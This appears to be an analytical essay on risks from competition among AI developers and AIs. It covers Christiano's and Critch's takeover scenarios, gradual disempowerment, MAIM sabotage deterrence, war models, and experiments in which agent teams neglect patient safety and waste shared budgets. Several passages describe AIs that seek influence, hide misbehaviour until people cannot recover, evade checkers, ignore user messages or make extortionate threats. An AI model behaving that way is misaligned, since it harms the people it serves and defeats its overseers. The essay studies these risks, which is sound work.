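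Companies might at first use AI to raise profits by serving customers better, and later by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would use it to reduce complaints, eventually by hiding their failures. Investors would own increasingly valuable shares, but when they tried to use the money to achieve something, their advisers would only persuade them that they had succeeded. People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as the system grew more complicated, they would need AI to make these corrections too, and would have to train it on some other measurable goal. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

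The second half of Christiano's post describes something closer to a conventional takeover. Some AIs might come to seek influence for its own sake. Training wouldn't easily remove them, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. They would behave well as long as people could recover from their misbehaviour. Then a war or a serious cyberattack might make many automated systems fail at once, and the influence-seekers would stop cooperating. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens. The AIs wouldn't need to have planned this together.

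Competition could help here, because a company whose AI catches a competitor's AI cheating has a strong reason to publicise it. But this only works while the checking AI can detect the cheating, and Christiano expects that automated checkers would come under the same pressure to seek influence. Rivals that train similar models in similar ways may also miss the same problems.

Christiano presents both halves of his account as results of failing at alignment. In the first half, the AIs do what people measure and reward, which is only loosely "what their owners ask".

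### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch put more of the blame on competition. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how a "production web" could form.

Software companies sell AI management assistants that study a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Firms that allow this act faster, and the others must follow or lose business. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, start trading mainly with one another. One of them develops an AI engineer that improves the management software. Within a few years most of the human staff have left on generous retirement packages, and the firms can operate without anything from outside.

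Customers don't complain, because they get excellent goods at very low prices. Regulators lose track of the firms when they stop using ordinary money. Competition law doesn't help either, because its test is whether consumers are worse off, and they aren't. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives don't include keeping humans alive, the factories are well defended and too many people depend on them. The firms go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

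Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the automated firms, but some countries relax their rules to attract them. Those countries boom, and stricter ones either do the same or lose most of their influence. Critch's point is that the ending is always the same. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that keeps going whichever people or companies carry out each step. His harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, which carries on if one member wanders off. Fixing one company's AI wouldn't stop such a process, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate.

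What happens to the shareholders is puzzling, because they still have a legal claim to the profits. If each firm's AI really served them, it would go on earning money that they could spend on food and clean water. Paying them would leave the firm with less to reinvest, but the resulting disadvantage may be small. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income its owner reinvests, and most owners reinvest 99% while one reinvests 95%. By the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, that owner's share of it has fallen by only about 31%, and she is nearly 7,000 times richer.

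An aligned AI would also warn its board that the firm was helping to destroy the water supply, so the story works only if boards stop listening. Perhaps meetings slow the firm down, so each board tells its AI to consult it less, while wishing that all the other boards would do the opposite. This is possible, but an AI that goes on to kill its owners because they told it to hurry isn't aligned in any ordinary sense. If AIs warn people honestly, the remaining danger is that everyone sees the problem but any firm that stops first would fall behind its competitors. Governments have the power to solve that problem, and only a handful of them are big enough to matter. The production web therefore looks more like a story about imperfectly aligned AIs than about aligned ones, and competition explains why people would put up with the imperfections.

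### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument that doesn't depend on AIs seeking power or improving suddenly. They say that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. This dependence gives people influence even when nobody is trying to use it. Its importance is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

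In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has made up around 60% of national income for over a century. The economy is mostly people making things for other people. It responds to what people want because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to harder ones, but AI might eventually do nearly all cognitive work. An employer can copy an AI in moments and doesn't have to pay it a minimum wage. People may also stop spending years learning a skill that AI seems about to master, which would make AI more attractive to employers even before it can do the work well.

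Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever, through investments or state payments, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer get necessities such as land and energy. Even though relative disempowerment could look like a golden age, it might count as a catastrophe if it were permanent, because humanity would have lost most of its say over its own future.

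Cultures depend on people in a different way, because ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. An ideology that ruins its followers therefore tends to run out of them eventually. AIs that write, recommend and respond to most of what circulates would remove that limit. They could also find what hooks people much faster than people learn to resist it. As a small early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so the case shows only that AI output can feed back into later models in this way.

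States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This is one reason why governments have educated their people and given them rights, and even a dictator needs police who will carry out his orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives off AI companies to a rentier state, which lives off oil or some other resource and can afford to pay less attention to its citizens. Automated police would never refuse an order, and could spot a protest before it grew. (All this would make a deliberate seizure of power easier too, but the argument doesn't need anyone to attempt one.)

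The comparison with oil is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a healthy democracy, though it was already one before it found oil. Pensioners also complicate the comparison, since they do little paid work, yet rich democracies treat them rather well because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to be pensioners one day, and human officials count their votes. We can't learn from history how a state would treat its people if it needed none of them.

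### Why the institutions may not rescue one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy stops serving people and voters make the state step in, this often just replaces one problem with another. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Nobody would go hungry, but citizens would no longer fund the government and would depend on it for their income. To protect people from manipulative AI media, the government would need the power to decide what they may see. Giving voters more direct control over the state would make it more vulnerable to whatever is shaping their opinions. The companies that profit from automation can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

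Legal ownership may be less secure than it looks. English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and strong control over the law, but they still lost power to industrialists. Kulveit and colleagues take this example from Beren Millidge. It supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, since the landowners lost power but did not starve.

Governments could keep people in important roles by requiring human approval for certain decisions, limiting what AIs may own, or taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues favour such rules but expect them to be stopgaps. The more income a rule makes companies forgo, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the rule, the world's strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. This argument is probably too pessimistic about rules that cost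 an economy little. Many countries require human judges, who are slow and expensive, and no country has lost a war because of this. A bigger worry is that people will keep their roles in name only, as when a judge signs whatever an AI drafts. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest giving people AI delegates that can argue for their interests at machine speed, which is promising if the delegates are aligned.

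*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the argument for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for many tasks, those people would keep their bargaining power. Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely the whole chain of events is. Critch's personal estimate, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, was a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, on top of other risks from AI. Much of the argument against the production web applies to this estimate.

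### Selection among AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) adds a reason to expect the AIs themselves to get worse as they compete. Natural selection can occur without genes wherever there is variation, inheritance and differential survival, and AIs could meet all three conditions. Companies will give their AIs different goals and restrictions. They will copy successful designs and build new AIs from old ones, so traits will carry over. Some designs will spread while others disappear.

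The argument then turns on which traits spread. One company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things it can't. If the number of loosely restricted AIs grows by a fraction $a$ more per generation than the number of strict ones, the ratio of loose to strict after $t$ generations is

$$r_t = r_0\,(1+a)^t.$$

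If 1% of AIs are loosely controlled at the start and they spread 10% faster per generation than the rest, they make up half the population after about 48 generations, which would take four years if a generation lasted a month. Hendrycks thinks AIs that design their own successors could pass through generations in minutes. He calls the winning traits "selfish", meaning that they spread AIs' influence at people's expense, even without ill will. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish in this sense if it helps people build models that are more intelligent but harder to understand. One careful developer can't solve the problem, since less careful ones would outcompete it.

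However, selection can also favour traits that people want, as it did when they bred sheepdogs. For now, people decide which AIs to copy, and they don't usually want one that lies to them. Whether loosely restricted AIs spread depends on whether $a$ is positive or negative. If fines and lost customers turned their 10% advantage into a 10% disadvantage, they would fall from 1% of the population to less than 0.01% over the same 48 generations. Hendrycks's argument is stronger for misbehaviour that people can't see, because customers and courts can't punish it. His fastest scenario also requires people to have already handed AI development over to AIs. As long as a few companies train most of the leading models, they can inspect each generation before building the next, if competition leaves them enough time.

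### An experiment with teams of AIs

Alignment training usually concerns how one AI treats one user. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested what happens when AIs with that training work together. They compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each set-up about 30 times.

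In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost \$4,000, discharging one cost \$500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below \$1,000. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to at least \$1,445. The program's safety score was the percentage of cases it caught. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation.

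| Model | Team's shortfall in safety, sepsis task (percentage points) | Team's shortfall in safety, news task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a good result for a single agent is weak evidence about how a team of the same agents will perform.

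Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another AI read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tended to do all three less often. These differences accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. Even the 84% figure is only a correlation, because the experimenters didn't control which teams ran tests.

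Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help on the sepsis task either. The agents did better when the manager first wrote down the safety requirements and one programmer was in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code. This raised the average score on the sepsis task by 32 points, more than the 24 points by which a single agent had been ahead. On the news task, it closed about two thirds of the gap with a single agent.

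This is decent evidence that a group of aligned AIs can behave worse than any one of them would alone, even without competition, but it is weak evidence about rival states. The agents ran on the same model and shared a task, and they let problems through because each kept to its own part of the job. Governments in a race might see the danger and carry on because stopping would put them at a disadvantage. They also have a motive to expose one another's failures, which teammates lack. The remedy required a manager who could give one agent authority over everyone's work, and rival states have no such manager.

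### What a pause or an agreement would prevent

A pause limits how capable AIs become, but several of these failures also depend on how widely people use AI. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, companies could keep automating jobs with their existing models, and people could keep confiding in chatbots. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gradual loss of control, that preventing it depends in large part on how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are still met.

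An early pause would still prevent a lot. The production web can't form without AIs that can run companies, and influence-seeking AIs are much less dangerous while people can detect their deception. A pause would also interrupt the AI progress that *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes, and give governments time to measure what is happening, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make. A pause would protect far less if it came after AIs could already do most office work.

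Coordinated development has the same gap if the agreement covers only how developers build and test new models. Governments would also have to agree on how companies may use AI, for example through a common minimum tax on AI revenue or a shared list of decisions that people must make. No country inside the agreement could then attract automated firms by relaxing its rules, as some countries do in Critch's story. Such rules would be hard to verify, because inspectors can't tell whether a minister understands what she is signing as easily as they can count the chips in a data centre.

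Some of the failures don't require international rivalry. A single worldwide project would still have to judge its AIs by results that somebody can measure. People might prefer AI companions and AI news even without pressure from abroad. Two governments that had stopped racing each other could still get their revenue from AI companies and neglect their citizens. An agreement might even make this neglect slightly more likely, since competition with other states has been one reason governments wanted an educated and loyal population.

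## War and sabotage between rival AI powers

A government that fears losing the race to superintelligence could attack its rival's project, or start a war, before the rival finishes. Wars between sensible governments are hard to explain, because fighting destroys things they could have shared. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), a much-cited political science paper, gives two main explanations for them. Governments may misjudge each other's strength, since each has an incentive to bluff. Or there may be a deal that both prefer to fighting, but no way to make either side keep it.

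A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both reasons to AI. Satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are but not which algorithms run inside them, so a government could easily misjudge who is ahead. The post treats broken deals as the greater concern, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any treaty it had signed and nobody could punish it.

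### Striking before the balance shifts

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why a declining state might attack even if both sides know exactly how strong the other is. Suppose two states share a steady flow of benefits, and either can start a war in which the winner takes everything except a fraction $d$ that the fighting destroys. The rising state would win a war today with probability $p$ and a war next year with the higher probability $p'$.

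Take $p=0.5$, $p'=0.8$ and $d=0.2$. If the declining state fights now, it can expect $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ of the total. If it waits, the rising state will be able to get $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ by force, which leaves at most 0.36. The rising state could promise to hand over more than that, but next year it would have no reason to keep its word. So the declining state attacks. For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's set-up implies war whenever

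$$p' - p > \frac{d}{1-d}.$$

When war destroys 20% of what is at stake, an expected shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to justify it. When war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. This is reassuring about nuclear war, though a government that considered subjugation worse than ruin might still fight. But if a raid on a few data centres destroyed only 5% and settled the contest, a shift of just over 5 points would justify it. The danger is that a government plans such a raid and the victim retaliates.

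*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use superintelligence to destroy them as independent countries. Public promises usually work because leaders who break them damage their country's reputation and anger their voters. But a dominant United States would need a good reputation less, and its voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary. Its leaders could also be replaced, or change their minds once they had the power. Training the AI itself to respect other countries' sovereignty might reassure rivals more durably, if foreign governments had some way to check.

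Rivals may not need complete reassurance, because they don't know whether such an advantage is possible, whether America will get it, or whether America would abuse it. If a rival puts these chances at 30%, 50% and 20%, it sees a 3% risk of destruction. A partly believable promise that cut the 20% to 10% would halve that risk, which might be enough to prevent a war.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that one would happen: many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion could alarm a government at least as much.

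### When reducing one danger increases another

The same paper distinguishes the danger of losing the race from the dangers of war and of losing control of AI. Some policies reduce one of these dangers but worsen another.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should build a healthy lead so that it could use part of it to work on safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead makes the leader more careful. But a longer lead also gives the laggard more reason to attack, and each month the leader spends on safety gives the laggard more time to do so. Secrecy protects a project from theft, but it could also provoke an attack by a rival that wrongly believes the project is ahead.

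Officials who don't believe in superintelligence won't start a war over it, but they won't guard against losing control of it either. The risk of war might therefore rise just as governments begin to take safety seriously.

A race could also lead to war even if no country attacks to stop a rival's AI project. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so competition over AI raises the stakes in the existing dispute over the island. Weaker nuclear powers might automate their launch decisions for fear of a surprise attack, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. AI capabilities are harder to assess than missile stockpiles, so both sides might expect to win.

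Sharing safety research looks like an exception. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want its enemy to have an accident. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so the same reasoning applies to sharing alignment methods, at least those that don't also make AI more capable.

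### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed using the temptation to attack as a source of stability, an arrangement they called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). Each side would watch the other's projects, first by spying and later through inspections. The main warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research with no people involved.

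A state that saw this happening would start with covert sabotage, such as interfering with training runs. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. Because both sides would know this in advance, neither would begin a recursion, and both would come to prefer inspections to the risk of an attack by mistake.

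*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, separates two claims in the proposal. One is a prediction that such threats will stop America from building superintelligence alone. The other is a recommendation that America and China should advance slowly together under mutual threat. If the prediction is wrong, the case for the recommendation is much weaker, because the threats are supposed to keep the pace slow.

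Barnett and Scher list precedents: the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the United States and Israel launched cyberattacks on Iran's, and the United States launched cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that states sabotage dangerous projects, but they are poor evidence of stable deterrence. The Allies were already at war with Germany, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built its bomb anyway.

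### Where the threat may fail

*Hidden projects.* MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the plan circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that security at most AI companies is lax and that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground. This is a good answer while security stays lax. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if companies learn to keep out spies and hackers, states will have only missiles left to threaten with, and the arrangement will become dangerously unstable.

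Red lines on AI automation are unclear because AI takes over research gradually, and a state could approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But a nationwide blackout would be obvious, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether a rival has crossed a red line on automation, since AI coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies.

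Developers can recover from sabotage by restoring a damaged model from a saved copy and moving work to other data centres. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have hit. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think that attacks on the supply chain for AI chips could delay a rival by months or years. In MIRI's experience of war games, though, America and China often sabotage each other's projects and both keep going more slowly.

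If recursive self-improvement produced superintelligence within days or weeks, as MIRI considers possible, nobody could respond in time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have this process taking months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. A few months would be enough time for a missile strike, but perhaps not for the gradual escalation meant to make a strike unnecessary.

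Iskander Rehman and colleagues, the RAND critics, raise a more basic objection. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and would reveal its intentions by doing so. That would slow the project down, but it wouldn't necessarily deter a government that expects success to bring world dominance. To deter such a government, a rival would have to threaten something more valuable than the project, and that threat would look much more like ordinary war.

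### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is a deliberate echo of mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after a nuclear attack on itself. Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison is only a teaching aid. MAIM and mutual assured destruction differ on nearly every point.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
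|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | Building superintelligence, or automating AI research |
| How a rival would know | Explosions, or missiles on radar | Spying, inspections and judgement |
| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Disruption before the project succeeds |
| Cost to the offender | Its cities | Its project, perhaps only for some months |
| Need to identify the attacker | Essential for retaliation | Unnecessary for stopping a project |
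| How often states carry out the threat | Never, if it works | Perhaps repeatedly |
| How long it must last | Indefinitely | Some years, until inspections can take over |

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, stresses the first two rows, arguing that AI development has no line as clear as a nuclear attack. Timing may matter even more. A country whose missiles can survive a first strike loses little by waiting to see whether an alarm is false. But a country watching a rival's intelligence explosion may lose its only chance to intervene if it waits, which gives it a reason to act on poor evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this pressure exists but blame the race rather than their plan. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage even without the plan, so its value depends on whether agreed warnings and inspections would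 make mistakes less common.

### Attack, defence and small groups

The temptation to attack also depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easily attackers can overcome defenders. Superintelligence might help a country find its enemy's submarines or shoot down its missiles. James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts. Even an attacker with a 99% chance of stopping each of 200 warheads, independently, would stop all of them only 13% of the time. But a country that merely feared losing its deterrent might still launch too hastily in a crisis.

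In other areas, the balance may change as AI improves. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), argue that growing investment by both sides can help attackers first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability $q$, and the defender repairs those it finds. On average, $100q(1-q)$ flaws remain for the attacker to use. That is about 1 when $q$ is 1%, 25 when it is 50%, and 1 again when it is 99%. The most dangerous period may therefore come when AI is better than today's but not yet good enough to find nearly every flaw. Defense is harder in biology, because nobody can repair every human body as quickly as a programmer can repair software.

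Deterrence is also much harder when powerful AI reaches small groups, because a terrorist group may have no cities to lose, no fixed address and no wish to survive. The risk also grows with the number of actors. Two states that each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year pose a combined risk of 0.2%, whereas 10,000 groups with a 0.01% chance each pose a risk of 63%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. It predicts that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, in which case there would be no giant data centre to bomb.

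Governments that get each capability a year or two before everyone else could use the time to prepare vaccines, repair software and protect infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends building this kind of resilience regardless of who wins the AI race. It also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. This conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if each side's AI projects stay vulnerable.

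### Threats between AIs

If AIs negotiate for governments or for themselves, they could fail to reach agreement for the same reasons people do. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a research agenda on how such failures might happen and how to avoid them. Clifton wrote it at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that works to prevent extreme suffering.

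AIs may be better than governments at making binding commitments. For example, one AI could prove that it will keep a promise by letting another inspect its code. This might solve Powell's commitment problem. But the same ability makes threats more believable, and two AIs might commit to incompatible demands before either learns of the other's commitment.

An intelligent AI may still carry out its threats. Suppose it gains 10 if its victim gives in and loses 1 if it has to carry out the threat. Making threats benefits the AI on average as long as the victim gives in more than one time in eleven, so a rational AI might carry out nine threats for every one that worked. The most effective threat is to do whatever the victim most wants to avoid. If the victim is an AI or a government that cares about the welfare of others, the threat could be to create enormous numbers of digital minds and make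 them suffer.

Clifton discusses surrogate goals as one remedy. An AI's designers would make it care about preventing something harmless, such as the destruction of a worthless object, as much as it cares about protecting what its owners value. An extortionist could then threaten the object, and nobody would suffer if bargaining failed. This works only if the AI responds to such threats just as it would to real ones, and the extortionist believes that it will.

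All this is speculative, since nobody knows whether digital minds can suffer or whether advanced AIs would make such threats. But an outcome like this could be worse than extinction, and a ranking that scores every catastrophe as zero would not reflect that.

### Parity and enforcement

Rough parity between rivals makes war less likely only if they expect parity to last. In Powell's model, the expected change in power matters more than the current gap. A country that is six months behind and expects to stay there has little reason to attack, while one that is level but fears a rival's sudden breakthrough may have a strong reason. Parity also puts rivals under the most pressure to cut safety, and it might not reassure other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or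 stealing their models.

A pause removes the main reason for a preventive attack as long as everyone complies, but its members still have to decide how to respond to a secret project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This is still deterrence by sabotage, but it is an improvement because the parties have agreed beforehand on what is prohibited, and inspectors can provide evidence of a violation. MIRI would also set the limits much earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to see than automated research.

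Pausing AI development early leaves more time to stop violations. Suppose inspectors need four months to confirm a violation and governments need another three to stop it. If a violator starting from the pause's limit would need three years to build superintelligence, governments have plenty of time. Coordinated development allows more capable AI, and if a violator could get from there to superintelligence in six months, governments would be a month too late. Coordinated development therefore needs faster inspections and a faster government response than an early pause, and its limit can't safely rise faster than these improve.

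A single international project would leave no rival national project to attack, as long as nobody ran one in secret. But its members would still need a way to stop the host country from seizing the building and everything in it.

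## What competition does to resources and living standards

Rivals can waste a great deal without attacking each other. When two companies compete for a customer, some of their spending improves what they sell, and some only affects which of them makes the sale. The second kind counts as waste here because it adds nothing to what anyone produces.

### How much rivals spend on a prize

Economists often study this kind of waste with a model named after Gordon Tullock. Suppose $n$ equal rivals want a prize worth $V$, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If rival $i$ spends $x_i$ and the total is $X$, its expected profit is

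$$V\frac{x_i}{X} - x_i.$$

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by $(X-x_i)/X^2$, so it goes on spending until

$$V\,\frac{X-x_i}{X^2} = 1.$$

Equal rivals each spend $X/n$, and putting that in place of $x_i$ gives

$$X = \frac{n-1}{n}\,V.$$

Two rivals together spend half the prize's value, and five spend 80%. If the prize is \$100 billion, two companies each spend \$25 billion for an even chance of winning, though a coin toss would give them the same odds without the spending. Five companies each spend \$16 billion and can each expect a profit of \$4 billion.

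Rivals in real contests often spend much less than this. Companies spend surprisingly little on lobbying, given what governments can do for them, while players in laboratory contests tend to spend too much. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) explains both facts by assuming that each extra dollar of prize matters less than the one before. If a prize's value to the rivals grows only with the square root of its size, quadrupling the prize halves the share of it they spend. The formula may therefore exaggerate the waste in a race for an enormous prize, although the assumption might not hold for a government that thinks it is fighting for survival.

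### What the AI build-out buys

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that five technology giants would spend up to \$828 billion on infrastructure this year. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by late October Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had also committed to \$1.3 trillion of future leases and \$1.9 trillion of other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years, and some of the orders are unrelated to data centres. *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (Axios, 2026) cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that seven companies have about \$3 trillion in commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets. The two totals cover many of the same contracts, so they should not be added together.

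Most of this money buys buildings, chips and electricity that can serve customers whoever is ahead. Stanciuc mentions a warning from the research company Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off, but a data centre that loses money for its owner can still give its users cheap computing.

Duplicated training fits the definition of waste better. If five developers each spent \$10 billion to train nearly identical models, four of the five runs would add almost nothing. The \$40 billion wasted would be only about 5% of \$828 billion. Secrecy makes duplication worse, because companies repeat experiments that have already failed elsewhere. Bidding wars for researchers are mostly not waste, since the researchers get the money, though they may leave more useful work to take it.

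Matched military spending is the clearest example. If the United States and China each spent another \$100 billion on military AI and neither gained on the other, they would have wasted \$200 billion. Much military AI spending is secret, so the total is hard to estimate. Countries may also be matching each other in some civilian projects. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) describes countries adding computing capacity even when they have no clear near-term use for it, and gives the European Union's €20 billion plan for AI "giga factories" as one example of the expansion. But European companies and scientists could still use those computers.

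Even duplication isn't always wasteful, because rivals may try different things. If each approach to a problem has an independent 30% chance of working, five laboratories trying five different approaches have an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all try the same approach, the chance is still 30%, and together they spend five times as much as one laboratory would. Dasdan also argues that duplicated spending doesn't by itself prove inefficiency, since one would have to show that every participant would prefer to invest jointly.

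*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides the best evidence that commercial rivalry is productive. It tracks the models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models very easily. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. At least three quarters of what companies spend on new models in a year therefore only replaces value that competition has destroyed.

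Competition gives customers better models. After adjusting for quality, the price of using AI fell by about 70% a year, mainly because better models kept arriving. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a company improves its model, rivals lose about \$74 of profit for every \$100 of benefit that customers get without paying for it. The company ignores both amounts, and since the customers' gain is larger, it invests slightly too little in improving its models. The estimate holds rivals' strategies fixed, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch. It also leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which could easily outweigh a benefit of this size.

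*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, disregard for the danger that a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Only the contest is waste in the sense used here. An agreement that eliminated all duplicate spending might do little to reduce the danger, and a safer race could still be expensive.

### When agents share a budget

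A company has to pay for extra chips, which gives it some reason to use them carefully. Rivals that draw on a common pool have less reason to be careful. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests how AI agents handle this problem by comparing teams in which each agent works for a different person with a single agent that serves everybody. The tests used up to five leading models and 77 scenarios in four settings.

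In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Their agents could start jobs, stop them and send one another messages. The agents knew from their users' deadlines which of their own jobs mattered most. The experimenters scored each group by the value of the work it finished, as a percentage of the best possible result. In another setting, four programmers needed automated tests before a software release but had too few machines to test everything in time. In a third, agents at a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients and find new appointments for the people they displaced.

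| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for everybody | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, % of best possible value | Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release, % of best possible value | Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, % of urgent cases handled properly | Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

The fourth setting was a group order or booking, such as a shared food delivery. One user made a specific request, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often placed the order before reading the message.

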